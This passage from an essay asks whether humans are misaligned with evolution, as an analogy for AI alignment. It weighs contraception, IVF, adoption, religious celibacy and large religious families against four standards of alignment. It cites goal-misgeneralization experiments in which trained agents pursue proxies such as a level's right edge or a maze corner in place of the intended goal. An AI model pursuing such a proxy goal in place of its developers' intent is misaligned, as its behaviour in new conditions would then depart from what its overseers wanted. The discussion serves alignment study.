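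A commenter replied that infanticide is a terrible substitute for contraception. By the time a baby is born, its mother has already gone through a dangerous pregnancy that used a great deal of her energy. If infanticide had been nearly as good, modern contraception wouldn't have had such large effects on births. The commenter is right about the burden of pregnancy, but ancestral parents still had some choice, as Sotala argues.

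That choice may explain why some human drives have held up better than others. Langosco and colleagues found that the CoinRun agent did much better when just 2% of its training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. A little variety in training can separate a goal from its proxy. Ancestral parents constantly faced cases where sex alone didn't guarantee a surviving child, because the baby still needed care. Selection could therefore favour a direct love of babies, and most parents today still look after the children they have. But few ancestors could easily choose, before a pregnancy began, how many children to have. Selection therefore had little opportunity to make people want a large number, and modern behaviour departs furthest from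 fitness in the number of children people have. This explanation is a guess, but it fits both the care parents give and the number of children they choose to have.

#### From curiosity to rockets

Sotala argues more broadly that people still have the drives selection gave them but express them in new forms. Someone who plays computer games still enjoys stories, company and a feeling of skill, as hunter-gatherers did.

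One commenter accepted this but argued that drives differ in how closely they specify behaviour. Breathing and blinking are at one extreme, where the "goal" is hardly more than the behaviour itself, and abstract drives such as curiosity, altruism and the fear of death are at the other. People work out by reasoning which actions satisfy these abstract drives, so selection didn't fix the particular actions, and the same drive can lead to new ones when the facts change. Curiosity once led people to try unfamiliar plants, and it now leads them to launch rockets and do abstract mathematics. For nearly all of history, an observer would have seen no sign that humans wanted to eradicate diseases, but they wiped out smallpox after they learned how diseases work.

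Sotala agreed that the behaviour was new, but doubted that it was a sharp left turn. Ancient people would have understood the wish to destroy a disease, and those who had lost relatives to it might have cheered. People who crossed the Pacific in search of islands would have understood a race to the Moon. He suggested that if an AI's motives stayed this recognizable in new conditions, we would generally be happy with the result.

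He makes a good case that human motives have persisted. But an understandable motive can still reduce fitness. A woman from 10,000 years ago would surely have understood why someone might want sex without another pregnancy. An agent can be misaligned by the off-distribution standard without developing a strange new desire, as the CoinRun agent was.

Another reply to Sotala's critics went further, citing an experiment by Langosco and colleagues. They trained an agent, drawn as a mouse, to reach cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. The commenter called this highly consistent, because the mouse kept doing exactly what training had reinforced. That describes the mouse fairly, but it doesn't help someone who wanted the mouse to get the cheese. Someone else asked what wrong prediction this view could ever make,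 since it seems to say only that creatures have the traits they were selected to have.

### Would uploading our minds count as failure?

We can say that an agent's behaviour no longer serves the target only if we know what the target is, and we can't always tell that from its training. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line. They then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and it went for the gem 89% of the time. The agent had learned the wrong goal if it was meant to collect lines, but the right one if it was meant to collect yellow things, and the training rewards fit both goals equally well.

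*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity, where two goals lead to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. An AI developer can say which goal was intended, but nobody can do this for natural selection. This is why it was unclear earlier whether moving everyone's mind onto a computer would be a triumph or a catastrophe for evolution.

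The answer depends on whether the target is DNA molecules or heritable information in any form. In the comments on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell says the information is obviously what matters, and that future computers might run simulations of our ancestors that enormously multiply the information in human DNA. A critic objects that such a future would be mostly play, sex and adventure, which selection made people enjoy, and that success for evolution would look more like a world of programs striving to copy themselves. The critic adds that if "DNA" is defined loosely enough, almost any future will count as a success.

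A similar problem could arise without computers. People might edit their genes so thoroughly that few of today's gene variants survived, even though the population was healthy and growing. This would be a disaster if the target is the spread of existing human genes, but not if it is the number of humans.

TsviBT objects that Cannell picks his target after seeing the result. If we run a large search and then declare that whatever extreme outcome it produced was the target all along, nothing can ever be misaligned. We can avoid this by choosing a target first and keeping it, even if later outcomes are embarrassing. It would be just as unfair to insist on DNA molecules as the target only because people might one day abandon them.

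This ambiguity affects uploading much more than contraception. A child who is never conceived carries no DNA and no heritable information in any other form, so a couple who could afford a third child but choose a quiet house instead give up some success whichever target is used. Contraception is better evidence than uploading for this reason, and because it has already happened.

### World A or World B?

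One commenter on Cannell's post distinguished two possible worlds. In World A, human drives serve fitness only while conditions are fairly similar to those in which the drives evolved and people don't have too much power to get what they want. In World B, the drives would keep serving fitness even if conditions changed enormously and people became vastly more powerful. The commenter thought we are probably in World A, and asked what observations could settle the question without a long wait.

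Cannell replied by again citing the growth in human numbers since farming began, which is good evidence that human drives still led to successful reproduction in farming societies and cities. But for almost all of that time people had no cheap, reliable way to separate sex from conception, so most of the growth is little evidence of how they behave when they have one. Relying on it is like testing the CoinRun agent on thousands of new levels, with unfamiliar enemies and scenery, while leaving the coin at the right.

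A better test would be to study people who can control conception and have few obstacles to having more children. In World B, family size would rise as people gain money, health and help with childcare, while in World A they would mostly use these gains for other things. So far, falling birth rates in rich countries favour World A. If a country made housing and childcare nearly free and its people began having four children each, that would be strong evidence for World B.

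Fertility treatment provides some evidence on the other side. Contraception lets people have sex without having babies, but many couples also go through months of injections and appointments to conceive through IVF, which they wouldn't do if they wanted only sex. So at least one strong human drive is aimed at children themselves, and it persists when people can't conceive through sex. We may live in World B when it comes to wanting *some* children, but in World A when it comes to wanting many.

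Recent work on AI suggests that such mixtures can be predicted from an agent's history. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to seek objects of particular colours and shapes, some of them in two stages with different targets. They then offered each agent pairs of objects, in 276 combinations. Training had not specified how to choose between these objects, but the agents' preferences were fairly consistent. A single score for each object, set separately for each agent, predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. Agents trained in two stages often kept their preferences from the first stage through the second, even when the second stage no longer rewarded them.

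These were small networks in simple mazes, so the results aren't direct evidence about human birth rates, but they show that behaviour in new conditions can be predictable. We can't rerun human evolution with the stages in a different order, but we can ask which situations our ancestors met often. On that basis, we should expect the drive to look after a crying baby to be more reliable in unfamiliar conditions than the drive to have a fifth baby.

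### Is it unfair to test people where selection never acted?

Humans did not evolve with the contraceptive pill, so it may seem unfair to call them misaligned for using it. One version of this objection compares training to selective breeding. People bred dogs to behave well around humans in homes and on farms. Dogs have lower baseline levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, and many breeds hardly ever attack a person unprovoked. Since breeders selected dogs for good behaviour in particular environments, it would be odd to call them a failure for not maximizing their fitness in every environment. By the same reasoning, we should judge humans by how well they did in the environments that shaped them.

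The test is meant to find out what an organism pursues, and we can't learn that from how it behaves in its old environment. A family that wants to know whether its dog is gentle or just afraid of the father learns more on the day he is away than in all the years he was at home. The objection would be a good one if the test were meant to assign blame, since neither people nor natural selection did anything wrong when people failed to adapt in advance to a pill that didn't exist.

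A verdict on whether humans are misaligned should name the conditions they are judged in, because even a creature that sincerely pursued fitness could do badly in a strange enough environment. If someone secretly replaced the sperm in the world's sperm banks with salt water, a man who donated every week would have no children from his donations, however much he wanted them. Contraception is a much fairer test because its users know that it prevents pregnancy. The claim that humans are "misaligned off-distribution" is too vague to be true or false unless we specify which change in conditions we mean.

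### Is selection still correcting the problem?

Some commenters on Cannell's post replied that the experiment isn't over, because selection is "error correcting" and will eventually raise birth rates again. Courtiol (2012) found that the demographic, cultural and technological changes of the last 10,000 years haven't removed the potential for natural and sexual selection in humans.

The commenters may be right that selection will eventually correct human drives. But if those drives have to change before people will use contraception in ways that serve their fitness, then the present drives don't serve it well. Langosco and colleagues didn't train their agent on the moved coins before the main test because they wanted to know what the original training had produced. More training could have fixed the agent's behaviour without changing the answer to that question.

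Selection is also slow, and the pill has been on sale for less than three generations. Suppose 1% of people had an inherited wish for large families that gave them 50% more surviving children than everyone else, ten times the advantage of gene A. By the same arithmetic, the wish would still take about 23 generations, or roughly 570 years, to reach 99% of the population. One commenter argued that there is little comfort in a training loop "still running" if its product changes the world much faster than the loop can respond.

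Births could recover without people wanting children more. A population that kept forgetting its daily contraceptive pills could grow quickly for centuries, until it had access to an implant that works for years with nothing to remember.

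## Are humans misaligned if judged by what they would endorse on reflection?

The reflection standard judges people by what they would endorse after informed thought. A third child conceived because of a forgotten pill raises the parents' fitness, but it doesn't count under this standard because they didn't decide to have it. The standard could test whether people agree with evolution, meaning that they would adopt fitness as their goal if they understood natural selection. It could also test whether people agree with themselves, in the sense of acting on the values they would endorse.

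A violinist who understands evolution might decide after careful thought that she doesn't want children, and practise every day. Her goals differ from what evolution selects for, but she acts on them. Another person might want a big family more than anything, yet play computer games every evening and never meet anyone. What he wants roughly matches what evolution selects for, but his behaviour doesn't help him get it. If both die childless, this difference won't appear in birth records.

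### What would people refuse to trade for fitness?

Soares tests whether his readers agree with evolution by making them imaginary offers. In one, a reader would lose the enjoyment of art and beautiful scenery and get a module that produces the same useful behavior, such as settling in safe places with plenty of food. The module would use mechanical reasoning and have more foresight than evolved instincts. Anyone who valued beauty only as a means to having descendants should accept, but Soares would refuse.

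A reader might refuse to give up a love of art because it attracts partners. Soares removes this confound by supposing that the reader also becomes more desirable in other ways, exactly enough to offset the loss. He also asks readers to consider whether they object because of the children, nieces and nephews they would gain or lose, or because they are attached to the enjoyment.

People might also refuse because they dislike anyone tampering with their minds. But millions of people take weight-loss drugs that dull appetite, a very old evolved desire, because they want to be thinner or healthier. The comparison isn't perfect, since people can stop taking the drugs, but it suggests that people will weaken an evolved desire for the sake of something they care about, and that fitness usually isn't one of those things.

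Soares then asks parents to imagine that their children are about to move their minds onto silicon and will no longer have genomes. He asks whether the parents would protest that this destroyed almost everything of value, and he expects that they would go on loving their children. Love of children and concern for their DNA nearly always go together, and this case separates them. It doesn't separate love from concern for inherited traits, though, because a daughter on a computer might still have her father's temper. If selection favours traits regardless of what carries them, the parents could accept the move and still be aligned with evolution. A better test would be a child who changed so much that no inherited trait remained. Adoption provides a partial answer, since adoptive parents love children who didn't inherit their traits from them.

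Soares's harshest offer is to kill the reader immediately and use the same atoms to build something that spreads the reader's genes as effectively as those atoms can. A pure fitness maximizer would find this about the best offer imaginable. Most people would presumably find it abhorrent, though fear of death might be the only reason. Soares addresses this possibility by saying he would gladly let something replace him if it pursued his coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is roughly what he would want if he knew more and had thought for longer.

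Soares admits that he would accept partly because he expects the replacement to bring him back, which weakens this control. People sometimes knowingly die for their children or their country, and that is better evidence that fear of death isn't decisive. But refusing the offer shows only that people don't value fitness above everything else, since even a woman who would give up a good career for a fourth child could refuse it.

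A test that involves no surgery or death came up in the discussion of Soares's argument. Some parents say that they have few children in order to give each a better start. If they cared only about fitness, they should be tempted to make their children poorer, less happy or less stable whenever that would produce more grandchildren, and it would be strange for them to react with disgust. Parents usually pursue their children's welfare and the number of their descendants together, but if they had to choose between them, most would surely choose welfare.

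Soares concedes that small changes to human psychology probably can't raise fitness dramatically, because natural selection would already have produced them. A cautious person might therefore refuse a real offer because they believe the new module wouldn't work. But in the imaginary offers it does work, so someone who still refuses needs another reason.

### A humanity made of copies

In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, TsviBT reports feeling revulsion at the idea of a humanity made up only of TsviBT's copies. That outcome would score perfectly on relative gene frequency, since only TsviBT's version of each gene would be left.

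People might also dislike the idea because everyone else would have to disappear somehow, and because a single disease might kill a population of identical people. But even if everyone else lived happily and chose not to have children, and the copies were resistant to disease, many people would probably still be horrified, because they value other people and don't regard them as competitors for space in the gene pool.

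TsviBT also suggests Genghis Khan as the best-known candidate for someone who really pursued fitness, and thinks our revulsion at him is some evidence of what we care about. This evidence is weaker, because most people's revulsion is at the slaughter, and they might not mind a man who had as many descendants by donating sperm to willing recipients.

TsviBT also cites as evidence "actively hoping and plotting to end the regime" in which copies of DNA increase, and imagines that others are doing the same. But someone who wants to leave DNA behind might still want human traits to continue in another form, so this hope is evidence of misalignment only if evolution's target is DNA.

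*The Evolution Argument Sucks* is compatible with TsviBT's view, even though its author believes that most people want a future with many people who resemble them in body and mind. A person can want humanity to continue without wanting their own descendants to replace everyone else's. Wanting humanity to continue isn't the same as wanting fitness, because selection within a species depends on differences between its members, and most of what people hope to preserve about humanity is common to nearly everyone. A woman who would be just as happy for her neighbour's great-grandchildren to inherit the world as her own wants humanity to continue but is indifferent to her fitness.

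### Can people rebel against their genes?

Biologists and philosophers discussed whether people should adopt the "goals" of their genes long before AI researchers did. The biologist Richard Dawkins ended the chapter on culture in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) by writing, "We, alone on earth, can rebel against the tyranny of the selfish replicators." By replicators he meant both genes and memes, his word for ideas and habits that spread by imitation.

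Dawkins argues that genes can't give up an immediate advantage for a later one because they have no foresight. In his example, every animal in a population would be better off if all of them behaved peacefully, like doves. Selection doesn't keep the population peaceful, because an aggressive animal among doves does very well. People, however, can see that a "conspiracy of doves" would benefit them all, and can work out together how to maintain it.

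Steven Rose, Leon Kamin and Richard Lewontin accused Dawkins of inconsistency. They argued that if genes determine behaviour, he needs some mysterious free will to let people defy them. In an endnote to a later edition, Dawkins answered that genes have only a statistical influence on behaviour, which other influences can modify or reverse. He noted that his critics presumably had evolved sexual desires and had no trouble curbing them when necessary. He added that people already rebel against their genes in a small way when they use contraception.

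This answers the charge of inconsistency, but contraception is poor evidence that people have considered fitness and rejected it. A couple using a condom usually want to avoid a pregnancy and are not thinking about their genes. In *Two-Track Minds*, the philosopher Ronald de Sousa (2004), who concedes that the Pope is right to call condoms unnatural, recalls a Monty Python sketch in which a Protestant congratulates himself on being free to wear one. The Protestant has thought about the matter, but he is comparing himself with Catholics rather than defying natural selection.

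De Sousa was reviewing *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), in which the psychologist Keith Stanovich developed Dawkins's remark into a programme. Stanovich says that people exist because they once served to copy genes, though they commonly believe that genes exist to make copies of people. Having children doesn't copy a person. Stanovich points out that after five generations, a descendant has only about 1/32 of an ancestor's genes. Dawkins had made the same point about Elizabeth II, who was descended directly from William the Conqueror but quite possibly carried none of his genes. Anyone who wanted children as a kind of immortality might reconsider after learning this.

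Stanovich means by rebellion that people should use what they know about evolution and their own minds to "define their own autonomous goals". This doesn't require them to have fewer children. A couple who thought it over and had five children because they love family life would also be rebels by his definition, since the goal would be their own.

Explaining why anyone *must* rebel is harder. The computer scientist Harold Thimbleby, in *Break the shackles of genes and memes*, liked the provocation but wanted more coherent arguments, and would rather adapt society and its computers to human needs than fight human nature. The word "tyranny" doesn't supply a reason to rebel, since Dawkins himself says that purposes in genes are only a metaphor. The fact that selection built people to spread genes gives them no reason either to do so or to avoid it.

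A goal can also conflict with fitness without being freely chosen. Dawkins suggests that celibacy may spread as an idea because priests without families have more time to pass it on. A priest might sincerely endorse his celibacy after years of prayer, even if the value is common partly because it spreads well. The psychologist Susan Blackmore, reviewing Stanovich's book, also thought that memes complicate his account of a conflict between people and their genes.

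Cosmides and Tooby (2021), in *Adaptationism*, argue that from an evolutionary perspective, human rationality should not be measured against modern goals such as producing scientific knowledge. This is compatible with Stanovich, who wants people to reason well about goals of their own, because someone's mind can be very good at solving the problems it evolved to solve, and they can still decide that other problems matter more.

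#### Desires about desires

In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called a desire to do something a first-order desire and a desire to have such a desire a second-order desire, according to course notes from Pomona College. A second-order *volition* goes further and means wanting a particular first-order desire to move one to act. Frankfurt's example of the difference is a doctor who wants to feel his patients' craving for a drug in order to understand them, but doesn't want the craving to make him take the drug.

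Frankfurt also contrasts two addicts. The unwilling addict craves a drug and wishes that the craving didn't control him. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, takes the drug without caring which of his desires he acts on.

In these terms, a person agrees with evolution if they have a second-order volition to be moved by fitness, and agrees with themselves if they are moved by the desires they want to be moved by. Most people have probably never considered whether fitness should move them. They resemble the wanton on that subject, so applying the reflection standard requires predicting what they would decide.

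### Do people act on the values they endorse?

People often spend time in ways they don't endorse. Someone who watches short videos for three hours a day spends about 46 full days a year on them, and might be embarrassed to learn the total. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* observes that very few people, even among those who do this, would say it fulfils any goal they consciously hold.

The author uses such behaviour to argue that people's goals are better aligned with evolution than their actions are. Many people say they want their traits to continue. If much of what lowers their fitness isn't the pursuit of a rival goal, or of any goal, their behaviour is a misleading guide to their values.

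This explains part of the shortfall in children, but probably not most of it. Imagine a woman who could raise six children, wants three and has two. She may have missed having the third through bad luck, or because she let her thirties pass without deciding, and she may regret it. Only that loss could come from behaviour she wouldn't endorse on reflection. She never wanted the other three, and their absence reflects a real difference between her goals and what selection favours. Most people who use contraception also do so deliberately and would defend it.

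Behaviour that people disown on reflection can also increase their fitness. A married man who fathers a child in an affair he bitterly regrets has acted against his values but gained a descendant. If people acted only as they thought best, they would waste less time but also have fewer unplanned babies, and it isn't obvious whether total births would rise or fall.

#### Whose desire is it?

One might say that the man with the phone isn't choosing his videos. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon quotes a later paper in which Frankfurt compares events in the mind with events in the body. A person whose arm jerks in a spasm hasn't moved it. Similarly, Frankfurt says, some events in a person's mind happen to them, and we shouldn't attribute these events to the person.

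But people can complain about a habit without rejecting the desire behind it. A smoker may hate her cough without minding that she wants a cigarette. A man who stays up watching videos might likewise regret the lost sleep but still like the videos. If he would happily take a pill that let him watch all night without feeling tired, then he objected to the tiredness rather than to his desire to watch.

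The second-order desire isn't always the truer one either. One exercise for students in the Pomona College notes is to think of someone who would be freer acting on the desires they wish they didn't have. A woman whose family taught her that childlessness is selfish might wish she wanted a baby, while dreading every part of having one. Her second-order desire is in line with evolution, but it may express her parents' values more than her own. Few people would say she was doing what she really wanted if she had a child to satisfy it.

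### How reliable are the answers?

No survey or experiment seems to have put Soares's offers, or similar ones, to a representative group of people. The evidence consists of what a few writers report about themselves and expect of others. These writers are unusual because, unlike most people, they hope to end the age of DNA.

One person who replied to Soares disagreed, claiming to be fairly close to a fitness optimizer and to identify strongly with a "bloodline" that had lasted for generations. But this person didn't care about all their genes equally, and had no wish to pass on their mediocre eyesight. A gene for poor eyesight counts towards fitness as much as any other, so even this person endorsed only a modified version of the goal on reflection.

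A broader survey might find many people, especially religious people, who endorse having large families. But a couple with nine children who believe God commanded it would probably still refuse to let a gene-spreading machine replace them, since the machine wouldn't pray or raise their children in the faith. It is reasonable to guess that people of very different kinds would refuse to make fitness their only goal, even though they would disagree widely about how many children to have.

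Imagined choices are also a poor guide to real ones, as with the men who say they would donate sperm but never do. This matters less here than for the motivation standard, because the reflection standard concerns what people would approve of, which may differ from what they would do. But people can also be wrong about what they would approve of. Someone who is sure they would never want their mind on a computer might feel differently after watching their friends move onto one and enjoy it.

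The answer may also depend on how a person reflects. Stanovich says he chose words like "robot" and "survival machine" to provoke disturbing intuitions, because he wants people to look for an escape. A reader who has just learned that she is a robot built by molecules is likely to feel rebellious. She might feel differently if she had heard that all her ancestors, for billions of years, left offspring, and that she could be the first to fail. Both descriptions are accurate. If she wants a third child after hearing one but not after hearing the other, there may be no fact about what she "would" endorse until someone specifies how she reflects. She would probably refuse Soares's replacement offer after either description.

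#### The values people reflect with also evolved

The philosopher Sharon Street (2006) raises a deeper difficulty about reflection in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, where she argues that selection has pervasively shaped human values. People nearly everywhere think that they have more reason to help their own children than to help strangers, and creatures who thought the opposite would have left few descendants. The influence is indirect. Our ancestors inherited simpler tendencies to feel that some things call for certain responses, and considered judgements such as "one ought to help those who help you" grew out of these tendencies rather than being inherited themselves.

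Street argues that people cannot correct for evolution's influence on their values by reflecting, because reflection always means judging some values by others. They have no "uncontaminated tool" with which to inspect all their values from outside. For example, a father who decides against a fourth child because he wants to do right by the three he has is using one evolved concern to overrule another.

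She argues mainly against realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad independently of anyone's attitudes. A realist has to explain how selection, which favoured whatever spread genes, could have led people to the truth about value. If the two are unrelated, it would take an extraordinary coincidence for human values to be mostly right. If the realist replies that selection favoured ancestors who could perceive the truth, that is a scientific hypothesis, and Street thinks there is a better one. Caring for one's children helped people to leave descendants whether or not it was truly good, so we can explain why people value it without assuming that it is.

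Street's own view is antirealist. What is valuable for a person depends on which of their judgements would survive reflective equilibrium, a state reached by testing their judgements against one another and against the facts. On this view it doesn't matter that selection supplied many of the values people start with. People can still be wrong about particular things by the standards of everything else they care about.

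If Street's account of reflection is correct, selection produced many of the values that lead people to reject fitness as a goal. This is not a reason to dismiss the reflection standard, which concerns what people would endorse, whether or not they would be right to endorse it. An evolved value also need not be a desire for fitness. Selection gave a father his love for his children, but he loves the children themselves, not the fitness they bring him. Street also says that people can notice an evolved tendency, step back from it and decide to fight it.

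Her argument does show that the result depends on human history. She imagines people who had evolved more like social insects, with an overwhelming urge to serve the colony and little concern for their own survival. They might think it obvious that one should die to make room for a replacement that did more for the colony. But they would presumably refuse a replacement that spread their genes by ruining the colony, so they wouldn't have adopted fitness as their goal either.

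## Where do the four standards disagree about the same facts?

A species can pass any three of the four standards and still fail the fourth. Four invented species show this, since each fails a different standard.

Planners want as many descendants as possible, and would still want them after thinking it over. A new parasite kills most of their young. They nurse the sick, space their births and move to higher ground, but each pair still raises only one survivor, so their numbers halve every generation, falling from 1,024 to one after ten generations. They fail the outcome standard but pass the other three, because even in unfamiliar conditions they did everything they could for their fitness.

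Huddlers fail only the motivation standard. They want nothing but warmth and company, and have never thought about descendants. But huddling leads to mating and keeps the young alive, so a population of 1,000 doubles every generation and reaches just over a million after ten. When Huddlers spread to a hot country, they keep huddling for the company and multiply as before. If someone explained natural selection to them, they would gladly make descendants their goal.

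Brooders want descendants and would endorse wanting them. They grow from 1,000 to a million, and then a flood fills their valley with smooth white stones. Brooders know that the stones aren't eggs but can't stop sitting on them, so their real eggs go cold and their numbers fall by 10% a generation. Two generations later there are 810,000, which is still 810 times as many as at the start. They fail only the off-distribution standard, at least for now. (One could say that an animal that keeps sitting on a stone must want to. Brooders do, but they also want young, much as someone trying to give up smoking wants a cigarette and also wants to stop.)

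Breeders fail only the reflection standard. They raise four young per pair wherever they live, and want as many as they can get. They have never wondered whether crowding makes their young miserable. If they thought about it for an hour, they would conclude that it does, and they would stop.

A species' results on three of the standards therefore don't determine its result on the fourth. People are harder to judge than these species because they differ from one another and have mixed motives.

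### Adoption of unrelated children

*The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment*, an essay arguing that people have turned out fairly well aligned with evolution, lists adoption as one of the kind acts that lead people to pass on fewer of their genes. The size of the loss depends on who adopts. An infertile couple lose few descendants or none, though they might have spread more of their genes by helping to raise nieces and nephews. A fertile couple who adopt a stranger's child instead of having a third child of their own lose a child who would have carried half of each parent's genes.

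Adoption can pass or fail the motivation standard, depending on which motive counts. Adoptive parents want a child to love and bring up, which is close to what selection favoured, but someone who wanted to spread their genes as such would have no reason to adopt a stranger. *Adoption Does Not Increase the Risk of Mortality among Taiwanese Girls* notes that parents often prefer to adopt closer relatives, but that the care they give doesn't always depend on relatedness.

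Families in historical Taiwan sometimes adopted a girl who would later marry one of their sons and bear the family's grandchildren. If parents had given care according to fitness, these girls should have survived better than girls adopted for other reasons. Mattison, Seabright and colleagues (2018), in *Adopted daughters and adopted daughters-in-law in Taiwan*, found the opposite. Both groups had lower mortality than biological daughters, but mortality was lower still among the girls who weren't future daughters-in-law. Families may have chosen healthy girls to adopt. That would explain why adopted girls survived better than biological daughters, but not why the future wives had the smaller advantage.

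Adoption is a poor test of behaviour in new conditions because it isn't new. *Two wild female bonobos adopted infants from a different social group* describes Marie, who adopted an infant when she already had two dependent offspring. She nursed and carried it but groomed her own young more. *Non-kin adoption in the common vampire bat* suggests that such adoptions can be a by-product of normal parental care, because whatever makes a mother respond to her own infant may also make her respond to an orphan.

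Human adoption is better evidence about reflection, since it usually takes months of paperwork and the parents know that the child carries none of their genes. In *A survey of public attitudes toward uterus transplantation, surrogacy, and adoption*, Japanese respondents imagined that they or their partner had no working uterus. Only 8.2% would choose adoption, but that was about twice the share for each of surrogacy (4.1%) and a transplant (4.3%), either of which could give them a genetic child.

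The parents in *'Doing' kinship* had used donated eggs or sperm. Most considered genetics irrelevant to bonding with their children, but most also wanted the same donor for all their children so that the siblings would be fully related.

### IVF with one's own eggs and sperm

IVF is some of the best evidence that people are aligned with evolution, because many of them use this new technology to have genetic children. *Total IVF births soar to more than 13 million* (Lyne, 2025) reports an estimate of 13 to 17 million IVF babies between 1978 and 2024. A cycle started at age 35 leads to a live birth about 30% of the time, compared with 15% at 40 and 10% at 42. If the chance is the same each time, a woman of 40 who goes through three cycles has only a 39% chance of a baby.

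All this effort hardly matters by the outcome standard, because even 17 million people are only about 0.2% of the world's population. Georgina Chambers, one of the researchers behind the estimate, says in Lyne's report that IVF makes only a small difference to fertility rates, and might lower them if people delay having children because they expect IVF to work later.

IVF patients' motives are less clear than their persistence suggests. Hendriks, Peeraer and colleagues (2017), in *The importance of genetic parenthood for infertile men and women*, surveyed 195 people soon after their first consultation at a Belgian fertility clinic. Almost all (98%) preferred a genetic child, and about a third wanted only a genetic child. But they rated reasons related to passing on their genes only 3.5 out of 10 for importance, compared with 6.1 for experiencing a natural process.

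Both men and women also thought it more important for the child to be genetically their partner's than their own. Among men, 51% called their partner's genetic parenthood crucial and 42% said the same of their own. A person who mainly wanted to spread their own genes would have put their own parenthood first. Some people may have overstated how much they cared about their partner's genetic parenthood, but Hendriks and colleagues had asked partners to fill in the questionnaire separately.

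A 42-year-old woman who cared only about her genes would also consider other ways to spend the money. One cycle of fertility treatment gives her a 10% chance of a child who would carry half her genes, which is worth 0.1 × 1/2, or 0.05. A niece or nephew would carry a quarter, so paying for her sister's treatment would be better if it gave the sister more than a 20% chance of an extra child. Presumably very few patients do this calculation, because they want to be mothers.

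It is uncertain how much of this persistence would remain if couples weighed all their options. *'Genes versus children'* warns that couples with poor chances may keep hoping for a genetic child without considering donation or adoption, which might be more likely to succeed. Some would presumably change their minds, and others would decide that the genetic link was worth the worse odds.

### Religious celibacy

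A monk has no children, but he could still raise his inclusive fitness by helping his brothers have more. Micheletti, Ge and colleagues looked for this effect in 21 Tibetan villages in western China, where parents often sent a son to the monastery (*Religious celibacy brings inclusive fitness benefits*, 2022). Monks there don't inherit, which leaves more for their brothers. Men with a monk brother had 1.75 times as many children as men whose brothers weren't monks, and fathers of monks had 1.15 times as many grandchildren as other fathers.

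Von Pein, Harper and Zietsch (2023) objected in *No evidence that religious celibacy confers inclusive fitness benefits* that 1.75 isn't enough to make up for the monk's own lack of children. If an average man has one unit of children, two married brothers have two units between them, while a monk and his brother have only 1.75. They also argued that the comparison of fathers was unfair because it included men with only one son, and fathers would rarely send an only son to a monastery.

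The original team replied in *Studying human culture with small datasets and evolutionary models* (2023) that younger brothers who weren't monks had 0.45 children on average, compared with 1.08 for firstborns, so a younger son who becomes a monk gives up fewer children than an average man would. On these figures, the firstborn needs about 1.42 times as many children to make up for the loss. Among firstborns with only one younger brother, those whose brother was a monk had 1.59 times as many children as those whose brother wasn't. But 0.45 is probably too low, since some of the men were still in their teens or twenties and younger brothers had had less time to start families.

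When Micheletti and colleagues compared only fathers with at least two sons, the difference in grandchildren was no longer statistically significant. The data were compatible with anything from about 14% fewer grandchildren to about 51% more. The monk fails the outcome standard if we count only his own children, but nobody yet knows whether his family gains or loses descendants overall.

Applying the motivation standard requires deciding whose motives to judge. Parents usually sent boys to become monks between the ages of 7 and 10. By Hamilton's rule, because parents are equally related to both sons, they benefit if the brother gains more children than the monk gives up. The boy benefits only if his brother gains more than twice as many, because full brothers are related by 1/2. Parents' stated reasons include religious merit, poverty and keeping a herd undivided. None of these is a wish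 to spread genes, though keeping the herd together for one heir is close to wanting a thriving family.

Whether celibacy is a failure in new conditions depends on why it exists. Šaffa, Sherbaji and Mace (2026), in *Religious celibacy is linked to marriage and wealth transmission practices*, searched records of 352 societies and found celibacy in 51. It was more common in monogamous societies and in those where families pass down wealth, especially land. They interpret it as one way for families to reduce competition between siblings. If they are right, parents are applying an old habit of favouring some children over others in a new way. If celibacy is instead a mistake by minds that evolved for life in small groups, it counts against alignment. The study can't settle the question because it didn't measure how many descendants anyone had.

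A man of forty who is free to leave the monastery, and believes after long thought that he should stay, has endorsed celibacy on reflection, which a boy of seven can hardly have done. Under the reflection standard, the man's choice counts against alignment even if his brother has ten children.

### High-fertility religious communities

The Amish and the Haredim both do very well by the outcome standard. The Amish, a Christian group in North America who restrict their use of modern technology, average just over six children per woman (Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff, *Amish fertility in the United States*, 2025). There were about 421,200 Amish in 2026 (Elizabethtown College, *Amish Population Profile 2026*, 2026), and their number doubles about every 20 years. The Haredim, Israel's ultra-Orthodox Jews, are growing by around 4.2% a year (Israel Democracy Institute, *Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox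 Society*, 2025), which would double their number in about 17 years.

In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, TsviBT accepts that women who freely choose to have a dozen children probably do pursue fitness. But a woman can have a dozen children without aiming for any particular number. The Hutterites are a Christian group who oppose birth control, and *Modelling the age pattern of fertility* reports that their married women born until the early 1900s had around ten children on average. A couple who leave the number to God may mainly want to obey God, and might be just as content with only two.

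These communities show that people can know about contraception and still have large families. Stone and colleagues found no sign of birth control among Amish women on farms without phones, who probably belong to the strictest groups, and only modest signs of it in the wider Amish population. However, the Amish also avoid many other parts of modern life, such as higher education and smartphones, so they are only a partial test of how people behave under modern conditions.

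The Haredim are a better test because more of their women now have university degrees. All Israel News reports that their average number of children has fallen from about 7.3 to 6.2 in two decades. Its reasons include housing and living costs, greater awareness of women's well-being, and women's education.

At least 85% of Amish children join the church as young adults, which is some evidence that they endorse the life they grew up in, including its large families. This evidence isn't conclusive, because those who leave may lose contact with relatives. They could also endorse large families without endorsing fitness as a goal.

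### The cases side by side

In the table below, "for" and "against" mean that a fact counts for or against the claim that humans are aligned with evolution. A "T" marks verdicts that depend on the threshold for success. A "W" marks verdicts that depend on whether "wanting fitness" means wanting to spread one's genes as such or wanting children and relatives who thrive.

| Fact | Outcome | Motivation | Off-distribution | Reflection |
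|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth to 8.3 billion people | For (T) | Little bearing | Weakly for | No bearing |
| Chosen low fertility | Against (T) | Against (W) | Against | Against |
| Contraception | Matters only through lost births (T) | Against (W) | Against | Against |
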